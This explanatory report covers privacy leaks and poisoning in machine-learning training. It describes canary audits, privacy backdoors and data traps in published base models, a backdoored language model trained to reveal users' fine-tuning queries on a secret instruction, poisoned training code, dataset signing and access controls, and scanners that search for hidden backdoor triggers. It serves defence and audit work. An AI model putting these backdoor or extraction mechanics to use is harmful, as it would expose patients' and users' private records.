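Members of some consortia use cryptography to train a model on their pooled data without showing it to one another. The cryptography hides the records during training, but the finished model can still leak them. When Tramèr and colleagues let one of two parties mislabel its entire half of the data, membership inference against the other party's records improved. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the true-positive rate rose from 9% to 16%. That is much less than a targeted attack achieves, but the mislabeling affected every record the other party held.

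### An audit with invented people

A defender can measure this kind of leak by playing the privacy game with invented records, called canaries. The defender makes up a list of people, gives each a randomly drawn secret, and tosses a coin to decide whether each person's record goes into the training data. The records left out serve as controls. To imitate an attacker, the defender should also add decoys for some people in each group. Because the decoys are poison, they should go only into the training data for a separate copy of the model that nobody will use.

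After training, the auditor gives the model the text before each secret, ranks all the possible values by how likely the model finds them, and notes the position of the true one. The usual measure is exposure, in bits:

exposure = log₂(number of possible values) − log₂(rank of the true value)

For a six-digit number, a rank of 1 means about 20 bits of exposure, the maximum, and a rank of 500,000 means 1 bit, about what chance would give. Each extra bit halves the number of guesses needed to find it.

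Here is what a clinic might find after fine-tuning on 20,000 notes plus the test records. The figures are invented.

| Invented patients | Median rank among a million | Found within 100 guesses |
|---|---|---|
| In the training data, no decoys | 60,000 | 1 of 50 |
| In the training data, with decoys | 900 | 12 of 50 |
| Left out, no decoys | 510,000 | 0 of 50 |
| Left out, with decoys | 480,000 | 0 of 50 |

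The patients left out of the training data are a check on the audit itself. Their ranks should be close to 500,000. If they were much lower, either the numbers were not random or some of these patients' records got into the training data by mistake. The important comparison is between the top two rows. An ordinary audit, with no decoys, would have found one patient in 50 exposed, while an attacker who could write to the dataset would have exposed about one in four.

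Free text needs canaries too. *Planting and Mitigating Memorized Content in Predictive-Text Language Models* (2022) lists invented confessions, such as a sentence about winning a journal's paper award that ends with "bribe judges". The auditor checks whether the model completes the sentence with that ending. An invented record should not match a real person, since the model might later repeat a made-up illness or crime next to a real name. The inventory should list every canary so that somebody can remove them later.

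### How an audit can miss leakage

Ranking numbers by likelihood can miss a leak. Any language model gives 123456 a higher likelihood than 418463, so familiar numbers can rank above the true one even when the model has memorised it. Tramèr and colleagues corrected for this by comparing each number's likelihood under the target model with its likelihood under models that had not been trained on the secret. In the same setting, without poison, the correction raised average exposure from 3.1 bits to 7.4, so the uncorrected test had made the secret look about 20 times harder to guess than it was. Two comparison models gave most of the benefit. For a fine-tuned model, the base model can serve as a comparison model without further training.

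Small samples are another problem. If the clinic had found none of its 50 poisoned canaries, the true rate could still be almost 6% at 95% confidence, or nearly 1,200 of 20,000 notes. Measuring membership inference at a false-positive rate of 0.1% takes several thousand controls, because 0.1% of 1,000 controls is only one false alarm.

The canaries may also be easier or harder to extract than real records. A random number in an ordinary sentence tends to be memorable because it is unusual, so the audit may overstate the risk to a typical note. But it may understate the risk to a patient who has 30 notes repeating the same details, since each canary appears only once. Varying the number of copies shows how much repetition matters. Auditors should add the canaries before any filtering or removal of duplicates, so that they go through the same process as real records. If a filter deletes a canary,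 the auditor can't use it to measure memorisation.

Finally, an audit covers only the attacks it includes. The jump from 6.48% to 19.31% in Furukawa and Oprea's experiment came from more queries to the same kind of model, with no new method. A report should therefore state how many queries the auditor made, which decoys they used and what they assumed the attacker knew. For the invented clinic, it could read:

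"With decoys in the training data, we found 12 of 50 planted record numbers within 100 guesses (95% confidence interval 13% to 38%). We assumed that the attacker knew the text before the number. We did not test for leaks of free text."

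## Vetting base models and training code from others

A hospital can check every record in its dataset and still leak them if it downloads a base model or training code that someone has designed to capture training data. The attack is called a privacy backdoor if the tampering is in the base model, and code poisoning if it is in the training code. In both cases, the hospital's own training run copies the records into the model.

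### How a weight update can store a record

Feng and Tramèr (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, built base models that do this, using a property of a single neuron. A simple neuron multiplies each input number by a weight, adds the results together with one more adjustable number, called the bias, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. For an input of three numbers:

h = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b)

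When the output is zero, the training program leaves the neuron's values alone. When it is positive, the program changes them as follows, where g is the error signal that reaches the neuron and η is the learning rate:

change in wᵢ = −η × g × xᵢ

change in b = −η × g

Dividing the first line by the second leaves xᵢ, the input itself.

Suppose a patient's record consists of three numbers between 0 and 1: 0.6 for age, 0.4 for blood pressure and 0.9 for a test result. The attacker has published a neuron whose weights are all 1 and whose bias is −1.8. For this patient the total is 1.9 − 1.8 = 0.1, so the neuron responds. If η × g is 2, training changes it like this:

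| | w₁ | w₂ | w₃ | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1.8 |
| After the update | −0.2 | 0.2 | −0.8 | −3.8 |
| Change | −1.2 | −0.8 | −1.8 | −2 |
| Change divided by the change in b | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.9 | |

The last row is the patient's record. The attacker knows the published values, so anyone who gives them the fine-tuned model also gives them the record. The attacker doesn't need to know the learning rate or the error signal.

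Ordinary neurons don't expose people this way, because they respond to many records and the resulting updates add together. If a second patient with the values 0.2, 0.8 and 0.1 had caused an equally strong update, the division would give 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5, which is the average of the two patients' values and doesn't match either patient's record. Fine-tuning can take thousands of steps, so the attacker needs a neuron that responds once and then switches off permanently.

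The neuron in the example will now always output zero and never change again, because the largest total that any input between 0 and 1 can produce is 0.2 − 3.8 = −3.6. Feng and Tramèr call such a neuron a data trap. They connect it to the model's answer through a very large weight, so that the model almost always gives the captured record the wrong label, and the resulting error is big enough to shut the trap. With C possible labels, there is about a 1 in C chance that the label is right. The trap then stays open, and later records usually corrupt the record it holds.

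### What the traps recovered, and from which models

Feng and Tramèr first tried 64 traps in a small network that classifies the CIFAR-10 photographs. Most of the images they recovered were indistinguishable from the originals. They then adapted the traps to two transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They recovered recognisable greyscale photographs from an image model fine-tuned on the Caltech 101 collection. They also recovered whole questions, such as "how is easter sunday's date determined?", from BERT, a text model fine-tuned to sort questions by type. Some of these had stray words at the end. Across the tasks they reconstructed dozens of training examples, a small part of each dataset but one that includes complete records.

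For the transformers, the attacker had to read the fine-tuned model's weights, which anyone can do if the victim publishes the model. With queries alone, the researchers could reconstruct an image only from the small network, using fewer than 10,000 queries. These queries had to be arbitrary lists of numbers, not ordinary pictures. But queries alone were enough for perfect membership inference, which means determining whether a given record was in the training data. A neuron that responds to only one chosen record changes only if that record is in the training data, and the change shows in the model's answer.

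The attack also covered only classification, and the victim had to retrain all the model's weights. Many organisations now use cheaper methods such as LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the rest unchanged, and Feng and Tramèr did not test these. They mostly used fewer traps than there were labels, because a trap that stays open can wreck the training, and they reported only runs in which that had not happened. The tampering also made the model somewhat less accurate. BERT dates from 2018 and is tiny by current standards, so these experiments show that a base model can store records word for word, but give little indication of how many a modern chatbot would store.

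### Why a loose privacy budget is unsafe here

Differential privacy limits each record's effect whatever the base model, but its guarantee can be too weak to settle the matter. Usually, the training program caps the adjustment that any one record can cause and adds random noise. The strength of the guarantee is measured by epsilon (ε), often called the privacy budget, and a larger ε means weaker protection. At ε = 8, the guarantee is very weak, because the presence of one person's record can make some outcome of training roughly e⁸, or about 3,000, times as likely.

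Developers have accepted budgets like this because they expected real leakage to be far lower than the calculated limit. That limit is for a worst case in which one record's whole adjustment falls on a weight that no other record affects, and the attacker watches every training step. Feng and Tramèr made a base model in which the first condition holds at every step. In tests on image models with most of the weights frozen, an attacker who could only query the finished model learned nearly as much as the limit allows.

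The guarantee held, but the margin beyond it that developers had relied on was gone. Feng and Tramèr therefore consider privacy budgets above about 8 unsafe when the base model comes from an untrusted supplier.

### Base models that reveal who was in the data

A cruder attack works on language models and needs only queries. Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024), in a separate paper also called *Privacy Backdoors*, assumed an attacker who already holds certain records and wants to know whether a victim trained on them. The attacker trains the base model to memorise them before publishing it. When the victim fine-tunes the model, this reinforces its memory of the records in the victim's dataset while it forgets the others, so the difference between the two groups becomes easy to measure. For image models, the researchers instead raised the loss on every target record, so that fine-tuning lowered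 it sharply only for those in the victim's data.

The table shows the share of members that the attack detected at a false-positive rate of 1%. The language tests used a small model with 125 million weights.

| Fine-tuning data | Ordinary base model | Tampered base model |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 18.8% | 50.3% |
| Text with invented names, addresses and phone numbers | 24.2% | 96.3% |
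| Text with personal details from a public privacy dataset | 4.9% | 87.4% |
| MIMIC-IV hospital records | 2.4% | 93.3% |

In the earlier example, a clinic trained on 1,000 patients and somebody tests 100,000 local people. At the rates for hospital records, about 1,000 people would be flagged with an ordinary base model, 24 of them correctly, and about 1,900 with the tampered one, 933 of them correctly. The share of flags that are correct would rise from about one in forty to about one in two. However, the attacker would need a record for each of the 100,000 people beforehand and would have to train the base model on all those records. The test with the public privacy dataset had only 500 targets, and the researchers repeated each planted record ten times in the fine-tuning data, which makes memorising easier.

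Measuring performance would not have exposed the tampering. On ImageNet, the accuracy of the tampered and ordinary models differed by less than 0.2 percentage points after fine-tuning. On the hospital records, the tampered model ended with a lower loss on validation text than the ordinary one (1.28 against 1.48), so a hospital choosing its base model by this measure would have picked the tampered one. The loss was probably lower because the attacker had also trained the model on similar records to keep it useful.

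An attacker may not need the exact record. *Manipulating Transfer Learning for Property Inference* (Tian, 2023) describes an attacker who prepares an image model so that its internal signals differ when the fine-tuning data have a chosen property, such as containing pictures of a particular person. The attack scored above 0.9 on AUC, a measure of average performance on which guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) argues that property inference carries no significant privacy risk, because it reveals something about a dataset and nothing about a particular person in it. That is reasonable for a property such as the share of women in a census file, but it fails when the property is one person's presence. The paper allows a similar exception in federated learning, for a participant whose data concern only one or a few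 people.

### Base models that repeat the questions they were trained on

*Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes the attack most relevant to a company with a chatbot. Before releasing a language model, the attacker uses their own data to train it to follow a special instruction, which asks it to repeat a user query from its training data that starts with a given word. When a developer later fine-tunes the model on private conversations, it also follows the instruction for the new data, so anyone who knows the instruction can ask the finished chatbot for users' questions from those conversations. The attacker doesn't need access to the fine-tuned model's weights or any knowledge of the developer's dataset.

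The researchers fine-tuned two Qwen models and two Llama models, with between 3 billion and 32 billion weights, each on 5,000 examples of either general or financial questions. Under realistic conditions, they recovered at most 76.3% of the queries perfectly, or about 3,800 people's questions if each came from a different person. That maximum rose to 94.9% when they assumed that the attacker knew the opening words in the dataset. On the general questions, the average match between the model's replies and the real queries rose from 18.7% to 49.2% for the largest model and from 11.6% to 25.3% for the smallest.

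The opening words are not hard to guess. Zhang and colleagues found only 797 different ones in 50,000 examples from a public dataset. They also trained the model to answer that it had seen no such query when an opening word was absent, which helps the attacker tell real questions from invented ones. This worked only partly. In tests on whether an opening word occurred in the developer's data, the tampered models were right between 67% and 82% of the time.

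Three defences failed, or worked only by making the model much less useful:

- testing whether the base model is suspiciously good at a plainly worded request for its training queries
- fine-tuning for more passes over the data, in the hope of wearing the backdoor away
- fine-tuning with differential privacy

Zhang and colleagues trace the leak to training the model to predict the users' questions as well as the replies, which several popular fine-tuning programs do by default, including the version of Hugging Face's TRL that they examined. Furukawa and Oprea cut the leak from a different attack by about three quarters by training on the replies alone. The same change should help here, since it removes the cause that Zhang and colleagues identify.

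### Poisoned training code

Someone who writes the training code can leak more than someone who prepares the weights. In *A Method to Facilitate Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Learning Models*, Chen and Pattabiraman (2024) changed a training program's loss function and the structure of the model. The altered program creates a secret artificial input for each training record and makes the model memorise that input. To find out whether a person's record was in the data, the attacker queries the model with the matching secret input and checks whether the model has memorised it.

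An earlier attack had used artificial inputs to leak the records themselves. Encoding one small image took about 1,960 of these inputs, so the model could hold only 25 to 50 images before its accuracy suffered. Membership is a single yes or no per record, so the model has room to store it for the whole dataset. Chen and Pattabiraman's first version detected only 52% of members and made the model noticeably worse, because training on real and artificial inputs together interfered with learning both. Once they fixed this, the attack detected on average more than 99% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, with a loss of accuracy below one percentage point. They tested it on five datasets and 13 types of network.

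Standard privacy audits did not detect the leak. In one example, the usual membership test found 12–13% of members whether or not the code was poisoned, while the secret inputs identified all of them. The usual test queries a model with the training records or slight variations on them, not with the secret inputs that expose the leak. An audit with invented patients would miss the leak for the same reason, so a good result is reassuring only if the auditor also trusts the code that trained the model.

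Other poisoned code copies content into the model. *Don't Trust the AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes GradLock, an attack that writes training examples into chosen weights and stops later training from overwriting them. Compressing the model by rounding its weights or deleting some of them destroys data hidden by simpler attacks, but GradLock's examples can still be recovered. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) describes an attack that steals passwords and similar strings. Its code looks for them while training runs on the victim's own computers, so the attacker doesn't have to know in advance what they look like or where they are. A trigger later makes the model reproduce them character by character.

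Al Mamun and colleagues call this degree of control over training potentially unrealistic outside federated learning, but surveys suggest that developers are less cautious than that view assumes. In one survey cited by Chen and Pattabiraman, more than 64% of participants on average admitted to using outside code without inspecting it. In a small study in *Don't Trust the AI Ecosystem*, most participants failed to notice or question a malicious training program. Neither result shows how often anyone has published such a program.

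### Five checks, in order

| Check | What it catches | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted origin | Lookalike accounts and strangers' altered copies | A dishonest publisher, or one whom somebody has hacked |
| Matching checksum | A file that changed after publication | Tampering before publication |
| Safe file format | Commands that run when someone opens the model file | Anything in the weights |
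| Reviewed and pinned code | Suspicious steps in the program, and updates nobody has read | Changes too subtle for the reviewer, and anything in the weights |
| Isolated training | Code that sends data out during training | Data that leave inside the finished model |

Origin comes first because it is the only one of the five that offers any protection against weights tampered with before publication. Anyone with an account can upload a model to Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, and the site has many compressed or adapted copies of popular ones. It is safer to download the original from its developer and compress it in-house.

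Altering a copy has also become easy. In *TrojanMaxxing* (Bagchi, 2026), AI agents planted backdoors in models that process images and text by editing the weights directly, without any training. The backdoors succeeded in 93–100% of tests on content moderation and 78–100% on reading text in images. They changed the models' answers and did not capture data, but Feng and Tramèr's traps are also edits to weights, so agents may well be able to make those too. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) warns of a danger beyond leaks, which is that a poisoned model can lead a coding agent to run an attacker's commands. If a model's origin is doubtful, scanners that test its behaviour can add some evidence.

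A checksum, like the hashes that some image datasets now include, proves that a file is unchanged but not that its maker was honest. It should come from somewhere other than the download page, because an intruder who can replace the file there can also replace the checksum.

Some older file formats, such as Python's pickle, can contain commands that run as soon as a program loads the model. The safetensors format avoids this by storing only the model's weights and a description of them. As Wen and colleagues point out, this does not protect against a backdoor in the weights themselves. Some models also come with their own program files, which the loading software will run if the user allows it. These files belong under the next check, even if the weights are in a safe format.

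Reviewing code is the most laborious check, and past backdoors give little reason to rely on it alone. *Not In My Git Yard* (2026), a paper on backdoors in ordinary software, notes that people have mostly discovered them by chance, often after release. Automatic tests look for crashes, which backdoors seldom cause. The paper distinguishes between backdoors added during development and those added by tampering with the release, for example by breaking into the server that distributes it. Because a ready-made package may therefore differ from the source code, an organisation should build the software from the code it reviewed. Pinning means fixing the exact version of that code and of every library it uses, so that nothing changes until someone has read the update. The libraries need pinning as much as the main program does, as the LiteLLM compromise showed.

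A reviewer with limited time should start with the parts that load the data, calculate the loss and define the model's structure, because the attacks above work through them. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*, from Google DeepMind, describes model structures that pass one user's data to another when the system processes their requests together. The accompanying tool checks for this flaw automatically and can prove that a structure doesn't have it. It found more than 200 models on Hugging Face that leaked this way by accident. The tool protects people who use a deployed model, but it doesn't check for stored training data.

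Isolated training means running the job on machines that cannot connect to the outside. This stops a tampered library from sending the dataset to an outsider, but Chen and Pattabiraman assumed that their victim had already taken this precaution. In their attack, and in all the others in this section that target training data, the information leaks through the model when the victim deploys or shares it.

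An organisation that doubts its base model or code should therefore handle the fine-tuned model as if it were a copy of the dataset. Keeping the weights private would prevent attackers from reconstructing photographs and sentences as Feng and Tramèr did with transformers. It would not stop the attacks of Wen and colleagues or Zhang and colleagues, which need only queries, so a public chatbot whose fine-tuning data contain anything confidential should not start from a base model that nobody can vouch for.

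## Securing the stored dataset

Vetting sources, base models and code does little good if an intruder can later copy the dataset or change its labels. Whoever holds the data should decide what to keep, separate identities from content, limit who can read and who can change the data, record provenance, sign fixed versions, log access and changes, and delete data on schedule, roughly in that order.

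The main official guidance is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It recommends ten voluntary practices. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) only encourages organisations to review the guidance.

### Keeping less

Passwords and encryption make a theft less likely, while data minimisation, which means holding only the personal data that a purpose needs, also limits the harm if a theft succeeds. A record that an organisation never stored cannot be stolen from it or memorised by its models. Minimisation can also keep out poisoned data. For example, dropping the comments from scraped web pages removes private people's arguments and a place where strangers can easily plant text.

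Large web datasets contain a lot that isn't needed to train models. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) audited DataComp CommonPool, a public dataset of 12.8 billion captioned images from web pages crawled between 2014 and 2022. They downloaded a random 0.1% of it (12.8 million items), used software to flag possible personal information, and checked flagged items by hand. They found credit cards with names and security codes, driving licences, passports, Social Security numbers and birth certificates. Some of the documents belonged to children.

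They counted résumés more systematically. A keyword search of the text inside images produced 3,634 that they could download, of which 805 were legible résumés or cover letters and not obvious fakes. For 168 of these, they found a matching person online, usually on LinkedIn, with at least three details in common. As the sample was a thousandth of the dataset, the estimate for the whole is:

168 × 1,000 = 168,000

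The paper's headline figure of "at least 136,000" is the lower end of a 95% confidence interval that extends to 200,000. The true number is probably higher, because the search relied on a few English keywords and the count left out anyone the researchers could not find online. Some résumés gave the applicant's religion, disability or passport number. Others included information about people who were not applicants, either referees' contact details or the birth dates of the applicant's children.

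### How CommonPool's filters failed

CommonPool's creators had tried to protect people. Their download tool blurs faces by default, using an automatic face detector. Hong and colleagues ran a second detector on 100,000 images and looked at the 1,445 in which only the second one had found a face. Of these, 854 showed real people and the rest were drawings or false alarms. For the whole dataset, that gives:

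854 / 100,000 × 12.8 billion ≈ 109 million images

Most of the missed faces covered an area smaller than 20 by 20 pixels, so many may be unrecognisable. But some were clear, 52 of the 854 images came with a name, and 48 showed a child. Users can also switch the blurring off, and the dataset includes the position of every detected face, which makes the faces easy to cut out. Blurring also does little to protect people who are named in the caption.

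The tool also copied Exif data, the information that cameras embed in photo files. About 102,000 images in the sample had location tags. The researchers examined 5,000 of these and found exact coordinates in 28.6%. The creators had not searched the text for identity numbers. Such a search would have been unreliable, because the auditors' own software often mistook random digits for identity numbers. People could ask for removal through an opt-out tool, but only if they suspected they were in the dataset.

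Stronger blurring might have reduced model performance only slightly, because the creators found that models trained on blurred images performed about as well as models trained on the originals. They could also have run a similar audit before release, but a clean sample would have left some doubt. If a sample of 12.8 million items had contained no passports, the full dataset could still have held up to about 3,000, at 95% confidence.

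Partial cleaning may also lead a model to memorise more of the personal information that remains, according to research cited by Hong and colleagues. An audit with invented records should therefore follow the cleaning.

### Separating identities, readers and writers

Some datasets have to contain records about individuals. A hospital, for example, can replace each patient's name and number with a random code, and keep the table that links codes to names on another system managed by different staff. The code should not be a scrambled version of the patient number, because an intruder who knew the method could scramble every possible number and look for matches. The NSA and its partners also recommend masking, which replaces sensitive details, such as addresses, with realistic false ones that are useless to a thief.

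These measures work well for columns in a table but poorly for free text and photographs. For example, a note about "the village's only midwife" identifies her even without her name.

The next step is to give each person and program only the access it needs. A clinic might divide access like this:

| Account | Can read | Can write |
|---|---|---|
| Collection program | Nothing already stored | New items, in a holding area |
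| Annotator | Items assigned that day | Labels on those items |
| Engineer who cleans the data | A working copy without names | A proposed new version |
| Approver | The proposed changes | A signature on the new version |
| Training program | One signed version | Nothing in the dataset |
| Keeper of the identity table | Names and codes, but no notes | Names and codes |

Programs need their own accounts, just as people do. In a draft outline of security controls for predictive AI, NIST (2026) suggests giving each training program an unshared account that can open only specific datasets. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, allows non-public training data only in the environments used for training and development. A copy on a laptop or a sales team's demonstration server would break that rule.

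Write access deserves as much caution as read access, because a contributor can use privacy poisoning to recover other people's records through the trained model.

Encryption protects data on stolen disks and in intercepted transfers. The agencies also recommend secure enclaves, which isolate data from the rest of a computer while a program processes it. Neither helps much against an intruder who has an engineer's password, because the system decrypts the data for any authorised account.

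### How a signed list reveals a changed record

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file of any size. With SHA-256, a common hash function, the fingerprint of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the fingerprint of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. A good hash function makes it practically impossible to find a second file with the same fingerprint, so a match shows that the file has not changed.

A digital signature stops an intruder from replacing a stored fingerprint unnoticed. The signer uses a secret key to produce a signature from the list of fingerprints, and publishes a matching public key. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the list, but only someone with the secret key can sign a different list.

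Suppose a clinic signs a list of hashes for four chest X-rays on 1 March and trains a model on 1 June. Each hash covers an image and its label. The hashes here are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| X-ray | True finding | Label, 1 March | Hash on signed list | Label, 1 June | Hash, 1 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pneumonia | Pneumonia | 8f2c | Pneumonia | 8f2c |
| 2 | Healthy | Healthy | 41d7 | Healthy | 41d7 |
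| 3 | Pneumonia | Pneumonia | c09a | Healthy | 5be3 |
| 4 | Pneumonia | Healthy | 7a16 | Healthy | 7a16 |

Before training starts, the program recalculates every hash and compares it with the signed list. X-ray 3 fails the check because somebody changed its label after the list was signed. If the intruder also replaces the old hash, c09a, with the new one, 5be3, on the list, the check still fails because the signature no longer matches the list.

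X-ray 4 passes the signature check although its label is wrong, because a dishonest annotator mislabelled it before the dataset was signed on 1 March. The signature proves only that nobody has changed the data since then. It does not protect against a poisoned web comment that was already in the dataset, or against an authorised person who signs a bad change.

The dataset should have a signed list of hashes, one for each record, because a single hash for the whole dataset would show that something had changed but not which record. The list should also include a version number, and the training program should check that it is the expected one. Otherwise an intruder could replace the current data and list with last year's, whose signature is still valid. The secret key used to sign the list should be kept on a separate machine.

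The agencies recommend that whoever revises the data sign the revision, and that a lasting edit, such as cropping an image, be saved as a new entry rather than overwriting the old one. They also recommend signature methods designed to resist quantum computers. If the check fails at the start of a training run, they advise stopping the run and auditing the whole database. Stopping the run is better than showing a warning, because an engineer with a deadline may well dismiss a warning.

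Earlier signed versions make recovery possible. ETSI recommends that operators be able to restore a "known good state". For the clinic, that would be the 1 March version. Restoring it would repair X-ray 3 but not X-ray 4.

Copying a file doesn't change its hash, so these checks can't detect theft. The log must also record who read the data, how much they read, and who changed it. It should be stored on a system that the dataset's administrators cannot edit, and refer to records by code so that it doesn't become another list of patients.

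### What the guidance leaves out

The 2025 joint guidance barely covers the people described in the data. The agencies treat personal details as sensitive information to mask or anonymise. Data minimisation appears once, in a table of life-cycle stages, but is not among the ten practices, so an organisation could adopt all ten and still store thousands of passports it has no use for. The practice on deletion concerns wiping drives before reuse or disposal. The guidance doesn't cover finding one person's records, deleting them on request, or telling people about a theft.

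The agencies suggest adding clean data to outnumber a few poisoned examples, but Souly and colleagues later found that extra clean text gave no visible protection against a simple backdoor.

ETSI adopted its standard in December 2025, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to endorse it. Under the standard, developers must document where their public training data came from. They should record at least the source, such as each scraped page's address, and the time of collection, so that they can check whether a page later reported as poisoned is in their dataset. Operators must tell users how the system will use their data, but the standard has no matching rule for people whose data is in the training set but who never use the system. Under the standard, developers and operators should also support "affected entities" after an incident. It defines these as individuals and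 technologies "not directly affected" by AI systems, so it is unclear whether a patient whose data is in a stolen training set counts.

NIST comes closer to protecting data subjects. Its proposed controls include consent and minimising personal information in training, and one of its two worked cases is a system that screens résumés. The proposal is only an outline, though. NIST had planned a full draft by June 2026, but in October its project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed nothing newer.

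In March 2026, Australia's cyber security centre, ASD's ACSC (2026), worked with agencies from seven other countries to update its guidance on AI supply chains. According to the summary in NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), the guidance covers data as well as models, software, hardware and outside services. Data suppliers therefore need vetting, just as software suppliers do.

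### Where the protections conflict

Provenance records can identify people. A page's address often contains a username, and Hong and colleagues traced one Social Security number to a social media account in the owner's name. If the number were deleted but the address kept, the address would still point to that person. The training copy can instead carry a random ID for each source, with the full addresses kept in a restricted table that staff open only to investigate a report of poisoning. The website's domain alone is often enough for a first search.

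A list of hashes can also expose people. Anyone who already has a copy of a file can hash it and check the list to learn with certainty whether the dataset contains it. Short records, such as nine-digit numbers, are at greater risk because a computer can quickly hash all billion possibilities and look for matches. Adding a long random number to each record before hashing, and storing that number only with the record, prevents both attacks.

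This also eases a conflict that the agencies mention but don't resolve. They want an append-only database, where people can add entries but not change old ones, yet they accept that some material will need deleting. If the organisation deletes a record along with its random number, the hash left in the database no longer reveals anything useful, but investigators can still see that a record existed and when it was added and deleted. Backups need deleting too, and the simplest way is to encrypt each batch with its own key and destroy the key when the batch is due for deletion.

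Deleting the stored data can, however, remove the evidence needed to investigate poisoning. ETSI notes that developers are likely to discover poison only after training, if at all, and by then the web page it came from may be gone. All of CommonPool's links worked when its creators built it in 2023, but 21.4% of those in the sample failed in April 2025. A developer who keeps only links may therefore have nothing left to examine. A hospital has less reason to keep a separate training copy, because the original notes remain in its clinical records and an extra copy adds more risk than evidence.

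It seems reasonable to keep provenance records for as long as the model is in use, to keep raw web pages encrypted for a fixed period, and to delete copies of patients' notes once they are no longer needed for planned training. The agencies advise against storing suspicious data at all, but a small sample under restricted access would help an investigator work out who planted it.

The conflict over openness is the hardest of these to settle. Hong and colleagues could audit CommonPool only because anyone can download it, and they worry that audits like theirs will encourage developers to hide their data. But CommonPool and its subsets had 2.2 million recorded downloads, and nobody can recall those copies. An earlier dataset, LAION-5B, went offline in December 2023 after a researcher found child sexual abuse material in it. A cleaned version followed eight months later, but releasing it did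 not remove the copies people already had. For data about people, letting outside auditors inspect the dataset on the holder's own systems before any release is safer. This allows less scrutiny than publication, but the holder can still correct a mistake.

### Evidence to ask for

A security policy shows only what an organisation intends. A reviewer should ask to see:

- the reason for keeping each kind of personal data, and the filters' miss rate in a sample that people checked by hand
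- the current permissions, exported from the system itself, with shared and unused accounts marked
- the signed list for the exact version behind each deployed model, and the log of the check before training
- the names of those who hold the signing key and the identity table, who should not be the same people
- one record, chosen by the reviewer, traced from its source to the training run
- one record that was due for deletion last month, which the reviewer then looks for in backups and working copies
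- a live test, in which someone changes one label in a spare copy of the dataset and the training program refuses to start

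## Screening data and models for poison

A signature can reveal changes made to a dataset after it was signed, but not poison that was already there, so the holder also has to look for poison. This means checking the data for bad records before training and checking the finished model for a backdoor. An organisation that downloads a model without its training data can only check the model.

### Filters for training records

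Deduplication removes records that exactly or nearly repeat others. It should catch an attacker who adds many copies of one record, as Tramèr and colleagues did with mislabelled photographs. It should miss the gibberish documents of Souly and colleagues, which shared little beyond a short trigger. Deduplication is useful even if nobody has attacked the dataset, because models are more likely to memorise personal details that are repeated.

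Outlier detection flags records that differ from the rest. A simple version measures perplexity, which rises when a text contains an odd string, so it should catch early triggers such as "cf". The natural-sounding triggers that came later are harder to catch. Zhang and Pei cite some written by AI agents that got past GPT-based detectors.

A more elaborate version needs a model trained on the suspect data, because it compares the records' activations, the numbers the model computes at each layer as it processes each one. If a network has learned to read stop signs with stickers as speed limits, the stickered signs may form a separate cluster among the records labeled "speed limit". A handful of poisoned records may be too few to form a visible cluster.

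Both versions are likely to miss poison that resembles the honest data, which is why the best filter in Furukawa and Oprea's test scored only 0.378. They can also discard rare but honest records, such as notes about an unusual disease or posts in a minority dialect, and the model may then work less well for those patients and speakers.

Quality classifiers score how closely a text resembles examples chosen as good. They will probably remove spam and gibberish but miss fluent falsehoods and poisoned comments on otherwise acceptable pages. Specialised checks can also miss poison. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) cites an attack that rewrites insecure code until it gets past standard security checkers, detectors based on language models, and human reviewers.

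Influence estimates start from a bad output and work back to the records that caused it. If training takes one small step on record z, the loss on output x changes by about

change in loss on x ≈ −η × g(z) · g(x)

Here η is the learning rate, and g lists how steeply the loss rises or falls with each weight. The dot means multiplying the two lists item by item and adding the results. A large positive total means that training on z made x more likely. If a doctor complains that a chatbot repeats a lie about her, an auditor can use the lie as x and rank the training records by this total. Accurate records about the same doctor will rank high too, so a person has to read the top-ranked records. The method can't find a backdoor whose effects nobody has seen, because the auditor has no x to use.

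### Searching for a trigger nobody knows

A language model may have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens or more, so there are about 3 × 10²² possible triggers of five tokens. Nobody can try them all. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found a way to shorten the search, which relies on models memorising some of their training data. The Microsoft researchers noticed that backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples more readily than clean ones. Their scanner works in four steps:

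1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and let it continue, using 510 different settings for how it picks tokens. On average, between 42% and 95% of the outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model and the backdoor.
2. Look for strings that recur in the outputs, with a technique that biologists use on DNA.
3. Put each string in front of a few ordinary prompts and score its effect. With a real trigger, the model processes the rest of the prompt almost without reference to the trigger, its output becomes less random, and its usual answer becomes improbable. Keep the ten best candidates.
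4. Ask 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the chemical symbol for gold, with and without each candidate. If a candidate makes the answers much more alike, flag the model.

The scanner needs to recover only part of the trigger. In the smallest model, just one of the trigger's five tokens set off the backdoor about half the time.

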